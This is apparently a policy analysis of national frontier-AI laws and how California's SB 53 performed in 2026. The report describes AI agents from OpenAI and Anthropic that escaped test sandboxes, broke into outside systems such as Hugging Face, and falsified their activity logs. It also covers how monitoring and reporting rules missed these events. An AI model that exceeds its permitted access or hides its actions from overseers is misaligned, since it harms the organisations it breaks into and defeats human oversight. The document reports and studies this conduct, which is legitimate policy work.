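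*South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that the Act's threshold will ensure very few models ever qualify. If Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 is even roughly right, the Act's vaguer conditions will matter more than the threshold in determining which models qualify.

The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry can impose it only after a company ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry has also suspended investigations and fines until at least January 2027, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

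Korea's rule on local representatives may be more useful against a foreign developer. It applies to AI companies with global revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as companies that meet the criteria.

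Korea's act became law in January 2025, eight months before California's SB 53, so Korea did not copy its frontier tier from California. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* traces the act's concepts to international discussions, including those on the EU's AI Act. The government later set the 10^26 figure by decree, and President Biden's 2023 order had used the same figure. Korea probably took the act's structure partly from Europe and the 10^26 figure from the United States.

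Korean companies have complained about the act, but mostly about parts other than its compute threshold. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying. Start-ups struggle with labelling and with deciding whether a product counts as high-impact. They don't train models with 10^26 operations, so the threshold doesn't affect them. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, does object to the threshold as a blunt test that measures inputs rather than performance.

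Even lawyers find the high-impact category hard to apply. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave at a seminar in Seoul in November. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the software. Kang wants the government to rule out that reading. A frontier-only law would have spared Korea this dispute, but it would also have given loan applicants no basis for claiming that the bank must tell them about the software.

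The frontier tier could still become stronger. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Seong-won, would let the state designate and manage individual models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, whatever their training compute. The science ministry was also consulting in the summer on a notice for operators above the threshold. Schwab and colleagues think the notice may add some of the incident reporting that the act lacks.

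A separate frontier law looks unlikely in South Korea for now. On 6 November the presidential AI strategy committee told ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The committee made an exception for cases where AI misuse is already endangering lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national action plan.

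### Japan and India

Japan considered something close to a targeted law and dropped it. In February 2024 a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a bill that would have let the government designate the developers of the most powerful foundation models. Designated developers would have had to test their models, share information about risks and report to the government, or face penalties.

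Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give advice, but the law has no fines. The government justified this approach by saying that Japan lagged behind other countries in using and investing in AI, and that existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with most of the risks.

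Japan's government purchasing rules cover some of what the 2024 draft would have covered. A 2026 guideline for ministries that buy generative AI includes check sheets for suppliers, with a verification step before release and another after a major update to the model. These requirements apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, but a large developer may find them hard to ignore if Japanese companies copy them. As of the end of July 2026, Japan had no binding rule aimed at general-purpose models.

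In March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry withdrew the permission requirement within two weeks.

In November 2025 the ministry published AI governance guidelines instead. They concluded that India did not need a separate AI law given the risks at the time, and that ministries could apply or amend existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection. All else being equal, the guidelines favour innovation over restraint. They call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action by itself, but they don't single out models by training compute.

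India did borrow the idea of incident reporting. Its AI guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and separate reporting from punishment so that companies will come forward. India's computer emergency team already requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its recent guidance includes AI-assisted attacks. As of the end of July 2026, the only binding instrument the survey found in India was a set of rules for online platforms. Platforms can lose their legal protection for users' posts if they fail to act on unlawful synthetic material, but the rules put no duty on the company that trained the model.

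### Brazil's pending bill

Brazil is the clearest case of a country following Europe. Its Senate passed a comprehensive AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. The Senate's version bans some uses, puts duties on high-risk ones and allows fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. It also has provisions on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term the EU's AI Act also uses. Schwab and colleagues include the bill among four that would require developers to evaluate their models, assess systemic risk and report serious incidents.

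The bill doesn't use a compute threshold, and it leaves the deadline for incident reports for a regulator to set later. Developers could not yet be sure whether the bill covered them or how fast they would have to report. At the end of July 2026 the bill was still in committee in the lower house, more than three years after its introduction. One obstacle is a clause that would make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, the same issue that delayed legislation in Britain.

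Meanwhile, Brazil has dealt with particular problems through other bodies. The council that governs its courts requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. The electoral court has rules on synthetic campaign material, and criminal law has provisions on AI-generated content. These rules are why Brazil ranks second to the EU in the survey's count of binding provisions, but none of them regulates model developers.

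### China's rules for its own developers

A frontier law in China would regulate Chinese companies, and the Chinese government already has far more power over them than the Australian government has over OpenAI. China has so far preferred to write separate rules for each kind of service. Kyrychenko and colleagues list the main ones, which cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (computer-generated or altered media) and generative AI. These took effect in 2022 and 2023, and rules for labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

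The generative AI rules require a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company's staff must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, put them to the model and check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

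The company sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests on the model before the file goes to Beijing. Filing is not formally a licence, but in practice a company can hardly launch a public chatbot without it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

This lets Chinese officials keep a service off the market before anyone uses it, which California's officials cannot do. But the assessment largely covers what a chatbot writes. The standard's list of risks begins with content that breaches "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding security holes in a hospital's computers.

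| Part of a frontier law | Nearest Chinese rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework that a developer must publish and follow | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025 | Government-backed experts wrote it, and companies need not publish their own |
| Evaluation for catastrophic risk | Security assessment before filing | Mostly tests the content of answers |
| Incident reports | Cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025, with deadlines of hours | No category for a model that deceives its developer or escapes control |
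| Duties during training and internal use | None in the generative AI rules | The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China |
| Compute or revenue threshold | Influence on public opinion | Covers hundreds of services, large and small |

The exemption for internal use is most relevant to the incidents of 2026. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was still in training. A similar Chinese prototype would fall outside the generative AI rules, though laws against hacking would still apply. The governance framework discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

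China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. Legal scholars also wrote drafts. One, from March 2024, proposed special duties for "critical" AI, including foundation models above some level of computing power, parameters or use. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) groups a draft Chinese AI law with the EU's Act and Biden's order as texts that tie extra scrutiny to training compute. If it means a scholars' draft, the comparison gives China too much credit, because those drafts have no official standing. Instead of passing a general AI law, the legislature has amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a short, general article on AI, which took effect in January 2026.

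CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all of them American, so on those figures a Chinese law that copied California's thresholds would apply to no Chinese developer. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had four Chinese models at the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fall just short of that threshold if only its pre-training were counted. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips and given them a strong reason to get more out of each operation, so training compute is a poorer guide to what their models can do.

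California's revenue limit would also work unevenly in China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have revenue far above $500 million, but two specialist developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, reported only about $43 million and $31 million for 2024, before they listed in Hong Kong. Both have grown since. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts. A Chinese frontier law would probably need a lower compute threshold and a capability test, and a revenue limit would tend to exempt some of the companies the law most needed to cover.

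China has been more ambitious abroad than in its domestic legislation on advanced models. It proposed a global AI body in 2025, according to The News' *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*, and has since agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States. Its agencies may see no need for a frontier statute because they can change a filing standard in months and call in a company's managers whenever they like. These powers don't help a foreign government whose residents run a Chinese model from published weights, since the filing covers only services to the public in China.

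### Present harms, investment and sovereignty

Governments that have refused or postponed a frontier law have some good reasons. Most of the harms that voters complain about, such as cloned voices, false campaign videos and unexplained credit refusals, fall outside such a law. The prohibitions in the survey mostly concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where existing law already forbids similar conduct and police or regulators already have powers. A minister with time for one AI bill can reasonably start with those areas.

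This argument is about what to do first, not whether a frontier law is a bad idea. Brazil's courts and electoral authorities did not need to wait for the comprehensive bill, and Brazil could also pass a short frontier law before it. The argument is stronger where the same few officials would have to write and run both laws.

Fear of deterring investment is harder to assess because it covers two worries. One is that foreign companies will stay away, which is not very plausible if the rule is a duty to report incidents. The other is that the rules will one day apply to a country's own companies. South Korea is funding domestic models and wants them to reach the frontier. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon thinks a country in the lead can moderate its pace, but a country trying to catch up is in a completely different position.

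The budget reflects the same priority. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust. A government with this priority has a reason to set its threshold too high for any Korean model to reach soon.

If governments avoid strict rules to protect their domestic AI industry, those with less industry to protect should be more willing to write such rules. Schwab and colleagues found some sign of this. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted the most demanding bills outside the EU, while several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. The researchers rightly treat the pattern as a question for further work, because none of the four bills has passed and drafting a bill commits a government to very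 little. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Concern for sovereignty can count for or against a frontier law. A government may not want to write American definitions into its own statutes, particularly when Congress could replace the laws they come from. It may also think it more urgent to get a fair share of AI's benefits, through access to computing power, training for its workers and models that handle local languages well. A law that applies only to foreign companies provides none of these. But a country also has limited sovereignty if it learns about an intrusion into its hospitals from a newspaper, and a legal right to be told would place little burden on it.

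### Countries left out of the rule-making

African, Asian and Latin American governments had little part in writing the frontier rules they might now copy. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, document how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of most of the world's population. For example, no African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after governments had adopted the text and begun signing it.

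The legitimacy version of the objection is that people should have a say in rules that affect them, even if the rules are good. A frontier law passed by Kenya's own parliament would largely answer this, because Kenyan legislators could change whatever they liked. The objection is stronger when a country relies on California's or the EU's rules without passing its own, since its citizens can't vote on either.

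The other version is that the rules would have been different if more countries had helped write them, and this one is a reason not to copy the text as it stands. Legislators from countries with many languages might have required developers to test safeguards in more than English. Others might have wanted someone to look for patterns across developers' reports. Every reporting duty in the survey requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no body is responsible for combining reports from different developers. According to the survey, the countries least able to detect such patterns are also those that would find a widespread failure hardest to absorb.

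Being left out of international AI talks doesn't explain every country's refusal to adopt a frontier law. Japan chaired the G7 when the group produced its code of conduct for advanced AI, South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, yet none of them has a frontier law with much force. Kenya had far less influence but is drafting one of the strictest bills in the survey. The bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and have the regulator accredit auditors.

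The bills in Kenya, Brazil and Chile are all comprehensive. A broad law is a sensible choice for a country that may not get another chance to legislate for years and has few other statutes to protect people from biased hiring tools. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most promising way for such countries to gain influence. A group of neighbouring countries could add the same frontier chapter to their broader laws, with their own common threshold for harm and one shared office to receive reports.

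## Do targeted laws work well enough to be worth copying?

California's SB 53 is the only American frontier AI law with a record to judge, because New York's and Illinois' laws don't take effect until January 2027. The law was tested in its first year, when AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computers without permission.

A frontier law is worth copying if it covers the dangerous models, it gives governments the information they need in time to act, and companies comply with it and behave differently because of it. SB 53 arguably covers the right companies, but it did little to inform governments about the intrusions of 2026. It is hard to tell whether companies comply with it or whether it has changed what they do.

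### Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, so it can at least apply to the company responsible for an unreleased model.

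Whether SB 53 covered Anthropic is less certain. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, but CSIS's May 2026 count included no Anthropic model above 10^26 operations. If the count was right, the law may not have applied to one of the two companies with the most widely reported intrusions. But the count relies on outside estimates, and Anthropic evidently expected the law to cover it, because in December 2025 it published a framework written for SB 53.

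Some dangerous models may fall below the threshold because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. If a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on distilling a small one from it, the small model isn't a frontier model under SB 53, even if it can do most of what the large one can. The company still has duties because of the large model, so regulators know which company to question. But if another business buys the large model's answers and uses them to distil the small one, SB 53 may not cover that business.

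Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while it runs. Many models do better on hard problems when they can reason at length or make repeated attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough computation to run the model. None of the thresholds in Ansari's review accounts for this.

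Running a trained model can take a lot of computation. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If a company has it write 10 million tokens on each of a million problems, the total is 4 × 10^24 operations, more than a fifth of the 1.8 × 10^25 needed to train such a model on 15 trillion tokens. None of this computation counts towards the threshold unless the company uses the results for further training.

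The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. The training-compute threshold cannot account for the risk of many agents running at once, because a model's training compute is the same whether its developer runs one copy or a thousand.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. The Reason Foundation, which supports a narrow law, notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take a tenth as many by early 2030. New models could then fall outside the law despite being as powerful as older, less efficient models that it still covers.

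Regulators also have to trust the number a developer reports. Cloud companies could provide a partial check, as Ansari explains in a paper on hardware, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But those records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and if a training run is split among several cloud companies, none of them can see all of it.

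Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Companies can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, and the threshold spares thousands of smaller businesses from proving that their models are harmless. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for initial screening, but not sufficient alone. Pistillo and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would combine them with tests of what a model can do and monitoring after its release.

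This reply works better for the EU than for California, whose officials can't designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general make rules, but the legislature replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. A country that copied the American threshold without adding a power to designate models would have the weaker system.

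### Are companies complying?

Under SB 53, companies publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites and don't have to file them with the state, so there is no official register of these documents. Companies also don't have to declare that the law covers them. New York's registration requirement should make it easier to tell which companies accept that they have duties under its law.

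Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That is worrying to hear from a senior legislator seven months after the law took effect, though it does not mean that companies were breaking the law.

Basic questions about how to apply the law were also still open in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists several, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The report is broadly sympathetic to the law. Its contributors know the field well, but several have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including California's Office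 of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The incident reports are confidential. The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers submit incident reports and summaries of the risks from using models internally, and where the public can also report incidents. The page doesn't say how many reports have been received. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the public can't request the reports under the state's records law. The first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. If it shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or companies failed to report.

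The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it was complying with the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

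This dispute shows a weakness in making a company's own promises enforceable. If the wording is ambiguous, the company can choose the reading that suits it and later rewrite the passage. A regulator with the power to interpret frameworks could settle such disputes without going to court, but California has not given anyone that power.

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by December 2026. California's biggest case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public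 nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still come up, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. SB 53 provides only civil penalties when a developer fails to publish, report or follow its framework. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

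### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when?

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them, KQED reported.

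California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Because the attack caused no injury or catastrophic harm, the only reporting category that could have applied was a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

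SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is slightly narrower than KQED's report that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and investigators from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The office could therefore have treated the attack as reportable if it also thought the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A country copying SB 53 should make clear whether such an important case is reportable.

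Other incidents became known in different ways:

| Incident | How others learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website in the spring | Reuters reported OpenAI's role in early September; OpenAI also reported it to the European Commission, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare portal in June | OpenAI told the Australian government in September |
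| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic found the cases by reviewing old test logs, told the organisations and published an account in July |
| OpenAI agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau | OpenAI disclosed this in late September, after a review |

Only OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German website clearly followed from a law on frontier models. The other disclosures depended on a victim noticing, a journalist asking or a company choosing to speak. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the German website incident or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

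The total grew much larger once OpenAI reviewed its past records. By the end of September it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it was analysing about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data to find more cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The company said the work could take months. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI was counting organisations and Bonta was counting incidents, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

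A shorter reporting deadline would have helped only after OpenAI knew what its agents had done, because even New York's 72-hour deadline starts only once a developer has reason to believe an incident occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time before it has to report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would fix part of this problem, although OpenAI proposed it while facing criticism over the attack.

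Without a reporting duty, officials had to ask for the facts afterwards. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was running its own industry-wide inquiry and that attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI. A mandatory report shared among these authorities could have reduced the duplicate questions.

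Even a subpoena may not produce a full account quickly. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

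The emergency office has a reasonable defence of the law. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If companies had to report every stolen password, a small office could easily miss the important cases. But this incident, in which hundreds of agents acted outside their developer's control, was close to the danger the law was written to address, even if the damage was limited.

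The legislature chose the narrow definition during negotiations in 2025. Amendments then limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who saw a problem had less protection than an employee who saw the same one.

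Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His claim is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But nobody can know how OpenAI or the state would have interpreted that condition. The bill also gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

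### Small, repeated and irreversible harms

Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gomez and colleagues that compares incident reporting under SB 53 and in the EU. The study found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up small related incidents, and no way to treat an incident as more serious because its harm would be irreversible.

The 2026 intrusions show why adding up damage across incidents matters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a $1 billion threshold for damage from a single incident. If agents from one developer caused $20 million of damage at each of 100 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no intrusion would come near the threshold if officials treated each one as a separate incident.

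A government can learn from near misses before anybody is hurt. Airlines and pilots have reported them for decades, and investigators use the reports to find faults that could cause a crash. A comparable AI report might describe an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage before staff stopped it. SB 53 usually doesn't require the developer to report such an event.

When harm is irreversible, a report under SB 53 may come after the best time to warn other governments. The law requires a report of stolen model weights only once somebody has been hurt, and the worst consequences may come years after the theft.

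The objection to wider definitions is that they would produce too much paperwork. The Reason Foundation already fears that companies will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and that officials will miss the useful information among them. A law can reduce the burden by requiring less detail about less serious events. A developer might have to report an intrusion into an outside system within 72 hours, give the regulator a count of contained escapes every quarter, and write a full account only if the regulator asks for one. The regulator could then spot repeated failures more easily without requiring a long report on each.

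### Has the law changed what companies do?

The clearest example of disclosure changing behaviour comes from Anthropic. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, told the August hearing that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. The review found the three intrusions. Anthropic halted its testing, told the affected organisations and brought in an outside group, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

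OpenAI's public account therefore led Anthropic to discover failures of its own. Supporters of incident reporting hope for this result, but SB 53 had not required OpenAI to publish anything. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI could have met its duty with a confidential report, and Anthropic might have learned nothing until the annual summary. A law meant to help companies learn from one another needs to provide for prompt warnings to them, with sensitive details removed.

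Since the attack, OpenAI has also assigned about 7,000 graphics processors to its review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Infobae reports. Two days of the review cost as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The company had much more to fear from lost customers, lawsuits and further intrusions than from a fine under SB 53.

However, KQED reports that an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes and justifies the change, so the law can make such changes easier to see but can't prevent them.

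The California Assembly's privacy committee noted in 2025 that SB 53 set no particular standards for companies' disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues describe the bill as a way to gather evidence while leaving companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices. That is a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to choose how much danger the public must accept.

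Illinois' yearly audits are meant to make it harder for companies to ignore their promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to report whether OpenAI had substantially followed its framework. The auditor would also have had a legal right to documents, whereas METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had only the access OpenAI chose to give them. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered 18 days and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

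An annual audit would not have solved everything. It could have come months after the attack, and it tests only whether the company kept its own promises. Nobody will know how much these limits matter until the first Illinois audits in 2028.

SB 53 may have an indirect effect through other laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. A prosecutor can bring that kind of claim more easily when a company has made specific written promises, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish such promises. If the case succeeds, companies may take more care to follow their frameworks, and may also write them more cautiously.

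### Harms from ordinary systems

A frontier law could achieve everything its supporters hope for and still not help most people harmed by automated systems. Australian critics point to Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money. It averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system treated the difference between this average and what they had reported as undeclared income, and raised a debt.

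Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. Calculating the amounts did not require an AI model, let alone one trained with 10^26 operations.

Defenders of a frontier law answer that other laws can deal with such harms, and some evidence from the United States supports this. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children and given adults dangerous medical advice, according to Scripps News. California has also passed laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys containing chatbots, as the California Department of Justice notes. The state's frontier law evidently did not stop its legislators from addressing everyday uses of AI.

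Robodebt shows why that answer is incomplete. The debts were unlawful under existing social security legislation, yet the government pursued them for years. Another statute would have helped only if it had given somebody the power and the will to stop the scheme early. A comprehensive AI law might not have covered the scheme, because it worked by dividing a yearly income by 26, which is not AI under most definitions. Australia would do more to prevent a repeat by completing its promised framework for automated decisions in government than by widening a frontier bill.

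The objection is stronger when a government uses a frontier law as a reason to do nothing else. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Such counts depend partly on what gets reported, but few of these incidents can have come close to meeting a frontier law's definition of catastrophe.

### What to copy and what to change

The first year of SB 53 supports some parts of the law more than others.

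| Part of the law | Evidence by December 2026 | What a copying country should change |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Companies can produce one, but there is little sign that it prevents incidents | Let a regulator reject a weak or ambiguous framework |
| Compute threshold | Easy to apply, but misses some routes to dangerous capability | Add powers to designate models and update the number |
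| Incident reports | The definition left out the best-known intrusions of 2026 | Include escapes, intrusions and thefts of weights that injure nobody, and require notice to the affected country |
| Monitoring of models in training | Companies missed their own agents' intrusions, and SB 53 has no separate duty to monitor for them | Make such monitoring a duty |
| Independent audit | None before 2028 | Give auditors access to incident records and let them assess the framework itself |
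| Penalties | None publicly known under SB 53 | Tie the maximum to revenue and let a court order changes |
| Whistleblower protection | No public evidence of its effect | Cover contractors |

The case for wider incident reporting has the most evidence, because in 2026 several governments needed information that SB 53 did not require developers to provide. The case for audits and stronger frameworks still depends mainly on argument. A country could reasonably adopt both, but it should plan to review them after the first Illinois audits.

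California is already thinking about a stronger law. On 18 November the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation that include security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A country that copied SB 53 word for word in 2027 could end up with rules that California was about to replace.

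## What would the spread or failure of the targeted model change in international oversight?

If ten countries passed frontier laws, one incident could lead to ten reports in different formats that the regulators never compare. International oversight requires regulators to be able to use each other's information and findings. National laws would give them information to exchange, but governments would still have to agree on what to share and how.

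### From similar laws to joint oversight

Governments could start with definitions. Schwab and colleagues report that Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU's rules, also found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU. Governments can work around this without a single threshold by agreeing on the facts a developer must record, such as the number of injuries, the cost of the damage, whether anyone copied the model's weights and whether staff regained control. Each regulator can then apply its own legal test to the same record.

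Several regulators could also accept the same safety framework from a company. They would agree on its minimum contents, and each could ask for a short annex on local risks. Accepting the document would not oblige a regulator to accept the company's judgement of how much risk is tolerable. Australia's regulator could accept a framework written for the EU's Code of Practice and still find its security measures too weak, if Australian law gave it that power.

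Countries need more trust to recognise each other's evaluations. In a similar arrangement, the United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories under an agreement that took full effect for human medicines in July 2019. The American regulator first had to assess the inspectorate of every EU member state, and both sides kept the right to inspect for themselves. AI regulators would likewise have to examine each other's testing institutes before relying on them, and each could still make its own decision about a model.

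Recognizing another institute's test results saves money but removes some protection against mistakes. Suppose an institute has a 70% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability in a model. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If two of them accept the first one's result, the chance is 30%. Real institutes use similar methods, so their mistakes would overlap and the benefit of extra tests would be smaller. Having a second institute repeat the tests for the gravest dangers would still be sensible.

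A common incident report also needs a rule for when one government must warn others. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* for thresholds that identify incidents countries need to contain or respond to together. Without thresholds, regulators would either forward every report or decide case by case, probably in a hurry.

### One incident, reported separately and together

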